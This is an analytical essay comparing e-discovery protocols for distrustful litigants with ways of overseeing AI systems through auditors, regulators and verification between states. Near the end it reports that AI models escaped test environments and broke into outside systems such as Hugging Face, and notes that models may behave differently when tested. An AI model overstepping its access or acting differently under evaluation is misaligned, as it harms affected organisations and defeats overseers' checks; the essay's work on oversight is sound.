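6. The neutral works out which other documents could still be responsive, given the settled labels, and sends those to the distributor too.

### Ten emails and a false cut

Suppose there are only ten emails. The software scores them from 1 to 10, and those scoring 6 or more are responsive. With a single score, the boundary between responsive and unresponsive emails is a point on the scale.

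An honest manufacturer marks emails 6 to 10 as responsive. The neutral finds that email 5 is critical, because the true cut could lie just below it. Email 3 is not critical, because any cut that put it with emails 6 to 10 would put 4 and 5 there too. The distributor reads email 5 and agrees that it is non-responsive. The cut must lie between 5 and 6, so emails 1 to 4 stay private. The distributor has every responsive email and has seen one non-responsive email.

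Suppose the manufacturer claims that only emails 8 to 10 are responsive. Email 7 becomes the critical one. The distributor reads it and objects, and the judge agrees. Emails 7 to 10 are now confirmed responsive, and no email is confirmed non-responsive. The cut could be anywhere below 7, so the neutral sends the distributor all ten. By trying to hide two responsive emails, the manufacturer has exposed five irrelevant ones.

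Hiding a single damaging email from the middle fails even sooner. If the manufacturer marks 6, 7, 9 and 10 as responsive but not 8, no cut fits its labels, so the distributor gets everything at step 2.

### What the protocol guarantees

Under their assumptions, Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan prove that the distributor always receives every responsive document, that the calculations are practical, and that the manufacturer reveals least by telling the truth. They also prove that no protocol with perfect recall can reveal less. If a protocol kept email 5 private, the distributor would see the same documents whether or not email 5 was responsive, so the protocol would miss email 5 whenever it was responsive.

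They also show how the protocol could replace disclosure of a training set. The neutral draws a training sample, and the two sides follow the steps above on it. The distributor then trains a classifier on the documents it has seen, and the neutral applies it to the whole collection. If the distributor uses a support vector machine, a standard method that places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest documents on each side, it gets exactly the same classifier as it would from the full labelled sample. Had their assumptions held in *Da Silva Moore*, the plaintiffs would not have needed most of the irrelevant documents that MSL agreed to show them.

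In this version the neutral sends the distributor whatever the classifier marks as responsive, without the manufacturer's lawyers reading it first. The lawyers would have to remove privileged documents beforehand, and the distributor would have to trust them to remove only those.

The requesting party must also trust that the neutral has received every document. Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan consider this a modest requirement, because a lawyer who must hand over all documents cannot excuse a missing one by calling it irrelevant. But in *Qualcomm*, nobody had searched the laptop that held the decisive emails, so a neutral would not have received them either.

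### Honest mistakes and stray documents

The penalty for a false label does not depend on intent. Suppose the manufacturer's reviewer labels email 6 non-responsive in good faith. The neutral sends it to the distributor as the critical email, the judge finds it responsive, and the distributor gets all ten. Competent reviewers disagree about so many documents that this could happen in almost any large case.

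The protocol works even less well when no clean boundary separates responsive from non-responsive emails. Suppose email 3 is also responsive, perhaps because a salesperson discussed the price increase in unusual words. An honest manufacturer marks emails 3 and 6 to 10 as responsive, but no cutoff fits those labels, so it loses all its privacy. A dishonest manufacturer leaves out email 3. The distributor checks email 5, agrees that it is non-responsive, and never learns about email 3. The manufacturer therefore benefits from the kind of lie the protocol was meant to deter. Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan limit their proofs to collections with a clean boundary and describe collections without one as the most natural next problem.

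### A version that expects errors

*Error-Tolerant E-Discovery Protocols* (Dong, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with checks adapted to continuous active learning. A neutral third party runs the software, and in each round the producing party labels the next 1,000 top-ranked documents. The neutral party finds the cutoff in the ranking that best fits those labels, then sends the requesting party every document above it and any others the producing party marked responsive.

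The neutral then works down through the rejected documents below the cut and sends the distributor a random selection, weighted towards those nearest the cut. At the paper's settings, if the labels fit a cut perfectly, the distributor always sees the first nine rejected documents, and sees the 100th with a probability of about 9% and the 900th with a probability of about 1%. Out of 900 rejected documents, it sees about 50 on average. If five labels don't fit the cut, the average rises to about 210. If the judge finds that the manufacturer wrongly rejected one of the documents the distributor saw, the distributor gets the whole batch.

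With 99% probability, the manufacturer can hide no more responsive documents in a batch than the best possible cut would misplace. If a batch has 100 responsive documents and the best cut misplaces five, the distributor gets at least 95. In a more lenient version, the manufacturer reports just a cut, and the distributor gets the whole batch only if the checks show the cut was poor. This version tolerates individual mistakes, but the guarantee falls to 85 of the 100.

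The stricter version would catch the manufacturer's rule against sales messages early. When the first sales message reached the top of the ranking and the manufacturer rejected it, the distributor would probably see it and could ask the judge to rule before the software learned to rank similar messages low. The protocol is less likely to catch the withholding of a stray document like email 3. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a producing party could hide a responsive document far below the cut with little risk of detection.

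The experiments compared both versions with a review in which the requesting party sees every document that the producing party labels, using two requests from the 2009 Enron exercise over 30 rounds. The strict version revealed up to 50% fewer non-responsive documents with no loss of recall. The lenient version revealed up to 75% fewer, with recall at most 10% lower, but it still revealed about a fifth of the non-responsive documents reviewed for the request about prepaid deals. After 30 rounds that would be more than 5,000 documents, while the judge in *FTC v. Uber* ordered the disclosure of only 300.

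The tests assumed an honest producing party, so they measure the burden the protocol places on such a party, not how often it detects a dishonest one. The mathematical guarantees apply to one batch at a time. Neither version checks the documents that the software never selects for review, so the distributor would still need a random sample of those.

A judge could adopt the sampling rule without the rest of the protocol. A sample weighted towards the rejected documents that the software ranked highest would focus on disagreements between the reviewers and the software, unlike the purely random sample in *FTC v. Uber*.

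Stray documents may need a separate search. In *AI Suppression*, Hartline, Shan and colleagues (2026) studied American prosecutors, who must disclose important evidence that helps the defence. In simulations with artificial data, a single search for both incriminating evidence and evidence helpful to the defence could find all the incriminating documents and stop before it reached the helpful ones. For some collections, two separate searches worked better. If the distributor knew to ask, it could similarly request a separate search for sales messages.

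### How much must the manufacturer reveal?

*Verifying Classification with Limited Disclosure* (Bhandari and Shan, 2025) extends the 2022 protocol to any family of classifiers by changing how the neutral party tests documents. Suppose the classifiers in a family always give an email and its reply the same label. Neither label can change alone, so the 2022 protocol would count neither document as critical, and the manufacturer could hide both. In the new protocol, the neutral party sets the email aside as soon as it finds that the email is not critical. The reply then counts as critical, and the distributor gets to see it.

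For a flat boundary, the number of irrelevant documents the distributor must see depends on the margin, which measures how clearly the boundary separates the documents on a scale from 0 to 1. If the margin γ is above one third, the protocol reveals at most (2 + 2γ) ÷ (3γ − 1) irrelevant documents, however large the collection. That is 6 documents at a margin of 0.5 and 14 at 0.4. Below one third, the number can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, and the Enron collection has hundreds of thousands of dimensions. A wide margin is possible only if no documents are borderline, which seems unlikely in a lawsuit.

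Some misplaced documents are tolerable if the margin is otherwise wide. If the boundary misplaces up to ten documents, the limit at a margin of 0.5 rises from 6 to 66, and the distributor may miss up to ten responsive documents.

Bhandari and Shan also reduce the penalty for a false label. The manufacturer corrects the label and the neutral starts another round, so the number of irrelevant documents revealed grows with the number of errors. In the ten-email example, a manufacturer that first claims only emails 8 to 10 are responsive must concede that email 7 is responsive, and then email 6. In the next round, the distributor confirms that email 5 is non-responsive and the protocol ends.

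This is fairer to a reviewer who makes an honest mistake, but the dishonest manufacturer ends up revealing exactly what an honest one would. Bhandari and Shan do not prove that honesty is still the manufacturer's best strategy. A stubborn party that had hidden 1,000 documents could concede them one at a time, disputing each one, so the judge would need to impose costs or sanctions. Courts already reserve stricter disclosure orders for parties that have failed in some way. The Sedona Conference's survey of rulings finds no general duty to disclose a TAR process, but lists cases in which judges ordered disclosure because of deficient productions or misconduct.

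### Other arrangements for parties that distrust each other

No reported case seems to have used any of these protocols. Courts have more experience with neutral experts and with giving the requesting party the documents to search. Scholars have also proposed public test sets and zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a claim is true without revealing the information behind it.

| Arrangement | Who must be trustworthy | What the requesting party sees | Main cost | Use in court |
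|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal-disclosure protocols | The third party that holds the documents | Responsive documents and some others | Transfer of the whole collection; rulings on disputed labels | None known |
| Neutral expert or special master | The neutral | Usually the neutral's conclusions | The neutral's fees | Many cases |
| Search by the requesting party | The requesting party's lawyers | Nearly everything except privileged documents | Reading, which the requesting party pays for | Similar orders, as in *Progressive* |
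| Zero-knowledge proofs | The party that supplies the data | Only that a claim is true | Specialist design and computing | None known for TAR |
| Public test sets | The organisers of the test | Nothing from the case | Building and updating the collections | No known requirement |

### A neutral who reads the documents

A neutral expert could read the training set and report whether the labels were sound. Courts have so far given special masters broader tasks, such as writing the *Broiler Chicken* protocol or assessing the competing plans in *Diisocyanates*.

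Reading documents one by one is expensive. *Application of Zero-Knowledge Proof in Resolving Disputes of Privileged Documents in E-Discovery* (Cui, 2019) describes litigation over the painkiller Vioxx, in which the manufacturer, Merck, claimed privilege for about 30,000 documents. The judge read them all in two weeks but ruled inconsistently, finding one copy of a document privileged and exact duplicates not privileged. An appeals court suggested reviewing a sample instead. Two special masters then reviewed about 2,600 documents in three months, at a cost of $400,000, or about $154 per document.

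At the Vioxx rate, reading MSL's roughly 12,000 training documents in *Da Silva Moore* would have cost about $1.8 million, nine times what MSL first proposed to spend on the whole review. Responsiveness is usually easier to judge than privilege, so the actual cost would probably be lower. A sample of 300 would cost about $46,000 even at that rate.

A neutral, like an opponent, may not notice what a training set leaves out. The distributor could reduce that risk by telling the neutral what it suspects is missing.

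A neutral could also help a party that cannot afford an expert, if the judge makes the wealthier side pay. Endo (2018), in *Technological Opacity & Procedural Injustice*, warns that the cost of experts could wipe out the value of many small claims. Most early rulings on TAR involved parties that could pay for experts, so judges had little reason to consider this problem.

### Letting the requesting party search

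Guha and colleagues attribute the idea of making the requesting party run the TAR search to the legal scholars David Engstrom and Jonah Gelbach. In the simplest version, the manufacturer hands over its non-privileged documents, and the distributor's lawyers search them under a confidentiality order. The distributor does not have to trust the manufacturer's labels, and because it pays for the review, it has less reason to make extravagant requests like Lawson's.

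The order in *Progressive* came close to this, because the FDIC took on the work of reading the documents. Many plaintiffs lack a government agency's capacity to do that. Endo calculates that three supervisors who each handle 100 emails a day would accumulate more than 100,000 in a year, which is a lot to read for one employee's discrimination claim.

The manufacturer must trust its opponent's lawyers to disregard documents they had no right to read. A confidentiality order can forbid them to use a trade secret, but it cannot stop them from getting an idea for a new claim from an irrelevant email.

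The distributor could instead give a neutral a classifier it had trained, to run on the manufacturer's documents. Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan reject this because the distributor would need the manufacturer's documents to train the classifier. Bhandari and Shan add that a hostile distributor could design it to extract sensitive material. Language models weaken both objections, because the distributor could write a prompt without seeing any documents, and the manufacturer and the judge could read the prompt before the neutral ran it. The manufacturer would still need to check the results for privilege, and the parties could still dispute the prompt's wording.

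### Proofs that keep the documents secret

Cui explains zero-knowledge proofs with two balls that look identical to a colour-blind person. A friend wants to prove to her that the colours differ without naming them. The colour-blind person shows one ball, hides both behind her back, brings one out and asks whether she has switched balls. If the colours were the same, the friend could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

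In principle, a manufacturer could use such a proof to show that it ran one fixed classifier on every document in a fixed collection, with no quiet changes partway through. But the proof would not show that the collection was complete or that the training labels were right, because responsiveness is a legal judgement with no mathematical definition to check against.

Cui addresses privilege disputes, in which the withholding party wants to justify its claim without showing the document. Cui proposes a classifier that recognises privileged documents, trained on documents from the case or a large pool of other cases. Cui also proposes masking sensitive words and concepts before the opponent reads a disputed document. The classifier would bring back the argument over who trains it and on what, and Cui accepts that the parties would need transparency to trust it.

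Cryptography may be more useful for replacing the neutral. Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan note that secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their data, can often replace a trusted third party. *The Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022), a law review article, discusses this technique together with zero-knowledge proofs. With secure multi-party computation, the manufacturer could find the critical documents without giving anyone its whole collection. The distributor would still have to read those documents, and a judge would still have to settle disputes about them.

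### Public test sets

A public test set is a collection of documents with known answers that anyone can use to test a tool. Oard and Webber (2013), in *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, survey how researchers design such collections, including those of the TREC Legal Track, the research programme behind the 2009 Enron exercise. Guha and colleagues want a Sedona Conference working group to develop benchmark methods. Public results would reduce a frequent litigant's advantage over a party that sues once.

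These tests reveal nothing about either side's files, and many litigants could share the cost. But the test collections may not resemble the documents in a given case. A tool's score also depends on the test's own labels and settings, so it cannot show whether the manufacturer's lawyers trained the same tool on a narrow reading of the request.

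## What carries over to rivals who oversee a shared AI system?

The arrangements that courts have used and scholars have proposed assume that one side owns the classifier and the other side distrusts it. Rivals who oversee one AI system together are in a different position. They can borrow from document review only where the conditions that made it work also hold for them. Five conditions kept the disputes over TAR manageable:

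- A person can read a document and argue about whether its label is right.
- A judge can order a sample, settle disputed labels and punish deceit.
- The collection is finite, so the review ends and somebody can test the result.
- Confidentiality orders let a party show its documents without losing control of them.
- The parties can settle, or drop a demand that costs more than it is worth.

This list and the comparisons with document review that follow are inferences from the rulings, and no judge has set out the list. Lawyers, auditors and researchers have drawn their own lessons about overseeing AI from other evidence.

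Three current cases test the conditions: copyright suits against OpenAI, outside checks on AI companies, and proposals for rival states to monitor each other. The companies face two quite different checks, one by auditors they hire and one by the European Commission.

| Arrangement | Who runs the system | Who holds the data | What the distrustful party may see | Who decides disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
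| Document review with TAR | Producing party | Producing party | Responsive documents, sometimes a sample of rejected ones | A judge |
| Copyright suits against OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Training data in a secure room; evidence from samples of chats | A judge |
| Auditors under the White House accord | The AI company | The AI company | Whatever the company shows its auditor | The company, overseen by a committee of its board |
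| European Union rules | The AI company | The AI company | Documents, information and, where necessary, the model | The European Commission, subject to the EU's courts |
| Proposed agreements between states | Each state or its companies | Each state or its companies | Whatever the agreement allows | No court that both must obey |

### Inspecting the data behind ChatGPT

Authors and news publishers are suing OpenAI for training its models on their work without permission. All five conditions broadly hold, because these are ordinary lawsuits with ordinary discovery. But the training data is itself evidence in these suits, since the plaintiffs say OpenAI broke the law by copying it. Training examples in a TAR dispute are a means of finding evidence, and most have nothing to do with the case. OpenAI therefore can't rely on the argument in *Biomet* that an opponent has no right to irrelevant documents.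 The suits show that inspecting training data is practical, but a rival or regulator who only wants to know how a model will behave can't claim access on the same grounds.

In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let representatives of the writers Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates and Paul Tremblay examine its training data, which Futurism reports it had never shown to an outside party before. The representatives had to use a computer with no internet connection in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. A federal magistrate judge adopted the agreed terms, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024). The court in the New York Times's suit allowed inspection of ChatGPT's source code on similar terms, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). The law firm also describes an order requiring OpenAI to produce a training dataset that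 OpenAI considers proprietary. The judge who issued that order sealed even the size of the dataset and told the parties to file updated security rules under seal.

Access to the data did not give the authors suing OpenAI access to all of its other documents. In January 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) adopted OpenAI's compromise on which documents the company had to search, because the authors hadn't shown why the offer was insufficient. The searches covered complaints about copyright and OpenAI's efforts to stop its models from repeating training text.

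The publishers also wanted ChatGPT's logs, the records of its conversations with users. The logs are harder to handle than a company's emails because the users are not parties to the suit and OpenAI was deleting some of the logs. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve logs it would otherwise delete, and recorded that the court had known about the deletions since January (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). Judge Sidney Stein refused in June to reconsider the order. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they had used the model to infringe.

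The parties then settled this dispute themselves in October 2025, when the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the continuing duty to preserve new logs. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025) recommends that companies trying to escape an open-ended duty offer to keep data for selected groups of users, exclude some regions, set an end date, and bring figures on the burden. For an overseer, the dispute instead suggests agreeing on record-keeping before the system starts running, because an overseer can't sample logs that have been deleted.

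The samples were far larger than in document review. Under a protocol in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*, OpenAI had to draw a "control sample" and a "test sample" of five million rows of conversation data each. The sample size came from a formula in a music publishers' suit against Anthropic. OpenAI had to use its best efforts to anonymise the rows, then run keyword searches on the users' prompts within seven days of drawing the samples. In *FTC v. Uber*, 300 documents were enough to look for a habit of narrow labelling, but looking for something that happens once in a million conversations takes millions of them.

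PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) describes an October 2026 brief in which OpenAI says its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or 1.2 per million. If the 20 million were a random sample, a billion chats would contain about 1,200 such outputs, with sampling error giving a range of roughly 770 to 1,790. The figure also depends on what the expert counted as verbatim. A long passage with a few words changed might not qualify, and a narrow definition would lower the count just as a narrow reading of "responsive" inflates recall.

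A person can at least check whether an output matches an article. Whether the training was lawful is a legal question that the court must answer no matter how often ChatGPT repeats an article. According to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), publishers asserting 10.8 million works were waiting for a ruling in November.

In July 2026 the publishers also asked the court to sanction OpenAI, as ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reports. According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, they allege that OpenAI deleted chat logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search for their content in its training data and in ChatGPT's outputs. These allegations are unproven. If a judge accepts them, the case will resemble *Qualcomm*, in which the party with the evidence denied having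 it, more than any of the disputes over TAR. Whatever the judge decides, an inspector who receives a huge dataset should ask at the outset what search tools the owner has.

### Auditors whom the companies choose

Outside a lawsuit, there is much less to hold the parties to their word. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (which the White House now lists as SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator checks whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems found. The accord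 creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalised self-regulation.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

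A company can therefore hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards the auditor would presumably apply. The plaintiffs in *Da Silva Moore* similarly complained that MSL would train its software before anyone had set a pass mark. Later TAR cases suggest writing the test first, as the court did in *Broiler Chicken*.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could assess controls it had helped to design, or accept a narrow scope and issue a favourable report that customers might mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, independent review of the auditors' work, and reports that state what the auditor left out. Desai heads a firm that sells accredited AI assessments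 and would gain from such rules. But the criticism about scope matches the record in discovery, where search terms and early filters removed documents that no later test examined.

Some of what these auditors will check is as easy to judge as an email. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to ensure that models do not access computer systems "in unexpected ways". Auditors can often check this in system logs. Confidentiality is also easy to arrange, since the company picks the auditor and can require secrecy in the contract.

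The accord is weakest in its substitutes for a judge and for settlement between opposing parties. If the company refuses to show its auditor something, the auditor can only resign or complain to the board committee, which belongs to the company. When parties to a lawsuit settle on a lenient test, each has at least weighed its own interests. Here the company and the auditor can agree on a lenient test, and the people who distrust the company have no part in the negotiation. Courts had a closer equivalent in the special master, whom the judge appoints and to whom both sides can object. There is also no finished collection to test, because companies keep changing their models. Desai mentions one response, quarterly retesting, which is part of a joint offering by the AICPA (an accountants' body) and a company called AIUC.

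### A regulator that can demand access

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, without waiting for a company's invitation. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model with direct access where necessary, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can also restrict a model's access to the market. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million.

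The rules also require providers to publish sufficiently detailed summaries of the content on which they trained their models, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Such a summary resembles a description of a seed set without the documents. It could show a publisher that a provider had used news sites, but not how the provider had selected or labelled individual examples.

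The Commission is in a stronger position than most requesting parties because it both asks for the information and makes the first decision about whether the answer is good enough, although companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. The plaintiffs in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* had no comparable power to investigate first.

The Commission lacks people and early warning. Its evaluation unit has a staff of 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The insurer in *Progressive* hired eight lawyers for a single document review, and reading documents is easier than testing a frontier model. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act, complained that the EU had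 learned of this from a company blog post.

In *Qualcomm*, Broadcom learned of the missing emails only when an engineer testified at trial. The Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and lets anyone file a complaint. Judging by *Qualcomm*, such tips may matter as much as formal powers.

### States that check each other

Rival states would be closer to equals than a regulator and a company, but no court has authority over them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how the US and Chinese governments could each check that the other was keeping an agreement on AI development. It assumes that a state may spend billions of dollars on AI projects and potentially billions more on defeating the checks. Its aim is to make it "difficult to lie without getting caught".

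A government that hides a project is a much more determined opponent than any in the discovery cases. Guha and colleagues expected the threat of sanctions to deter most abuse of TAR, but no judge can fine such a government, and its officials may be rewarded at home for the deception. This suggests that checks between states have to detect cheating without relying much on the fear of punishment.

Rivals who oversee a shared AI system also have to find what the other side never declared. An undeclared data centre would pose the same problem as the unsearched laptop in *Qualcomm*, on a larger scale. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI development and deployment. Having several layers helps if a state can defeat one of them, much as a sample of unread documents catches errors that a sample of rejected documents misses.

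Such checks would suit some rules better than others. If a rule limited the number of chips in a training run, inspectors could count them, so they would have less to argue about than reviewers deciding whether an email is responsive. A promise to develop only safe models would lead to the same arguments over labels, and neither state would accept the other's reviewers.

Confidentiality is the hardest condition to meet. A lawyer who misuses a confidential document risks sanctions and the loss of their career, but an inspector who works for a rival government is expected to report what they learn to that government. The minimal-disclosure protocol from Northwestern could reduce how much each state reveals, but somebody would still have to settle disputed labels.

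States can still settle, though no judge pushes them to. Cerebras may have agreed to disclose its prompts because its lawyers expected a judge to order something similar. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that shocks may push states toward agreement instead, citing the diplomacy that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of September 11. It warns that even then, states might cooperate only if they can verify each other's compliance. Without such checks, it argues, governments fall back on blunt measures, such as American export controls on advanced chips, which also affect harmless uses. Judge Leen's order in *Progressive* was similarly blunt, making the insurer hand over nearly everything its search terms had caught.

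### When the rivals own the system together

In every arrangement so far, one party runs the system and another checks it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that an agreement between states could include procedures for making decisions together, but does not cover them. Rivals who govern a system together need such procedures, and the TAR cases offer only partial precedents.

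Suppose the manufacturer and the distributor settle their lawsuit and agree to run one model that reads both companies' emails and flags signs of price fixing. Each company supplies and labels training examples. The manufacturer labels its sales messages as harmless, the distributor does the same with its rebate emails, and the model learns to ignore both. When it later misses a sign of price fixing, the miss alone doesn't show whose labels were responsible, so the companies need a record of who supplied and labelled each example. Each could also label a blind sample of the other's emails, as the passengers' reviewers did with Uber's documents.

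The Sedona Conference's Principle 6 gives no guidance here. In a lawsuit, the producing party bears the cost and the risk, but joint owners share them, so neither has a better claim to choose the method. If each has a veto, either can block an update the other considers urgent. The experts who trained the software together in *Actos* could turn to a judge if they disagreed. Joint owners would need to name someone to fill that role before their first dispute.

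Rivals who own a system together may also both want it to fail, which is rarely true of opponents in a lawsuit. A distributor suing a manufacturer has a strong reason to expose a bad search, but two companies that might fix prices with each other would both benefit if their shared model missed the evidence. Rival AI developers designing a common safety test might similarly both prefer an easy one. Customers or the public would be harmed, so someone who represents them should be able to see the labels and order samples.

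### Questions without a correct label

A document classifier labels each email according to one question, which the document request defines. Reviewers often disagree about the answer, but a judge can settle it. A general model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, has no such request. If the distributor asks the shared model whether to accept a price increase, the distributor and the manufacturer may honestly prefer different answers. The owners can't measure recall on such advice by sampling, because they have no agreed list of right answers.

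The rivals can still pick out questions with checkable answers, such as whether the model contacted an outside computer, disclosed one owner's files to the other or gave the two owners different answers to the same question. They can check these by sampling outputs, much as courts sample documents. For questions without checkable answers, they can negotiate the written instructions the model receives. A neutral third party can then judge whether an output follows the instructions, although people will still read the same instruction differently.

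### Harm before anyone draws a sample

Courts usually test a document review when it is nearly finished. If a sample shows that the review missed emails, the judge orders more searching, and the distributor gets the emails late. That remedy fails when the error is an irreversible action.

As with documents, if a sample of 300 test runs contains no break-ins, an auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of runs would include one. For a system that carries out a million tasks a day, that leaves room for up to 10,000 break-ins daily. To show that the rate was below one in 100,000, the auditor would need about 300,000 clean runs, and even that would allow up to ten break-ins a day. The test runs would also have to resemble real use because a model, unlike a document, may behave differently when it is tested.

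Overseers can test earlier, and the Commission can evaluate a model before its release. But overseers would need to monitor developers' tests while they run, because a check timed for release would have come too late in two cases. OpenAI was still testing its models when they broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models also reached other organisations' systems from test environments.
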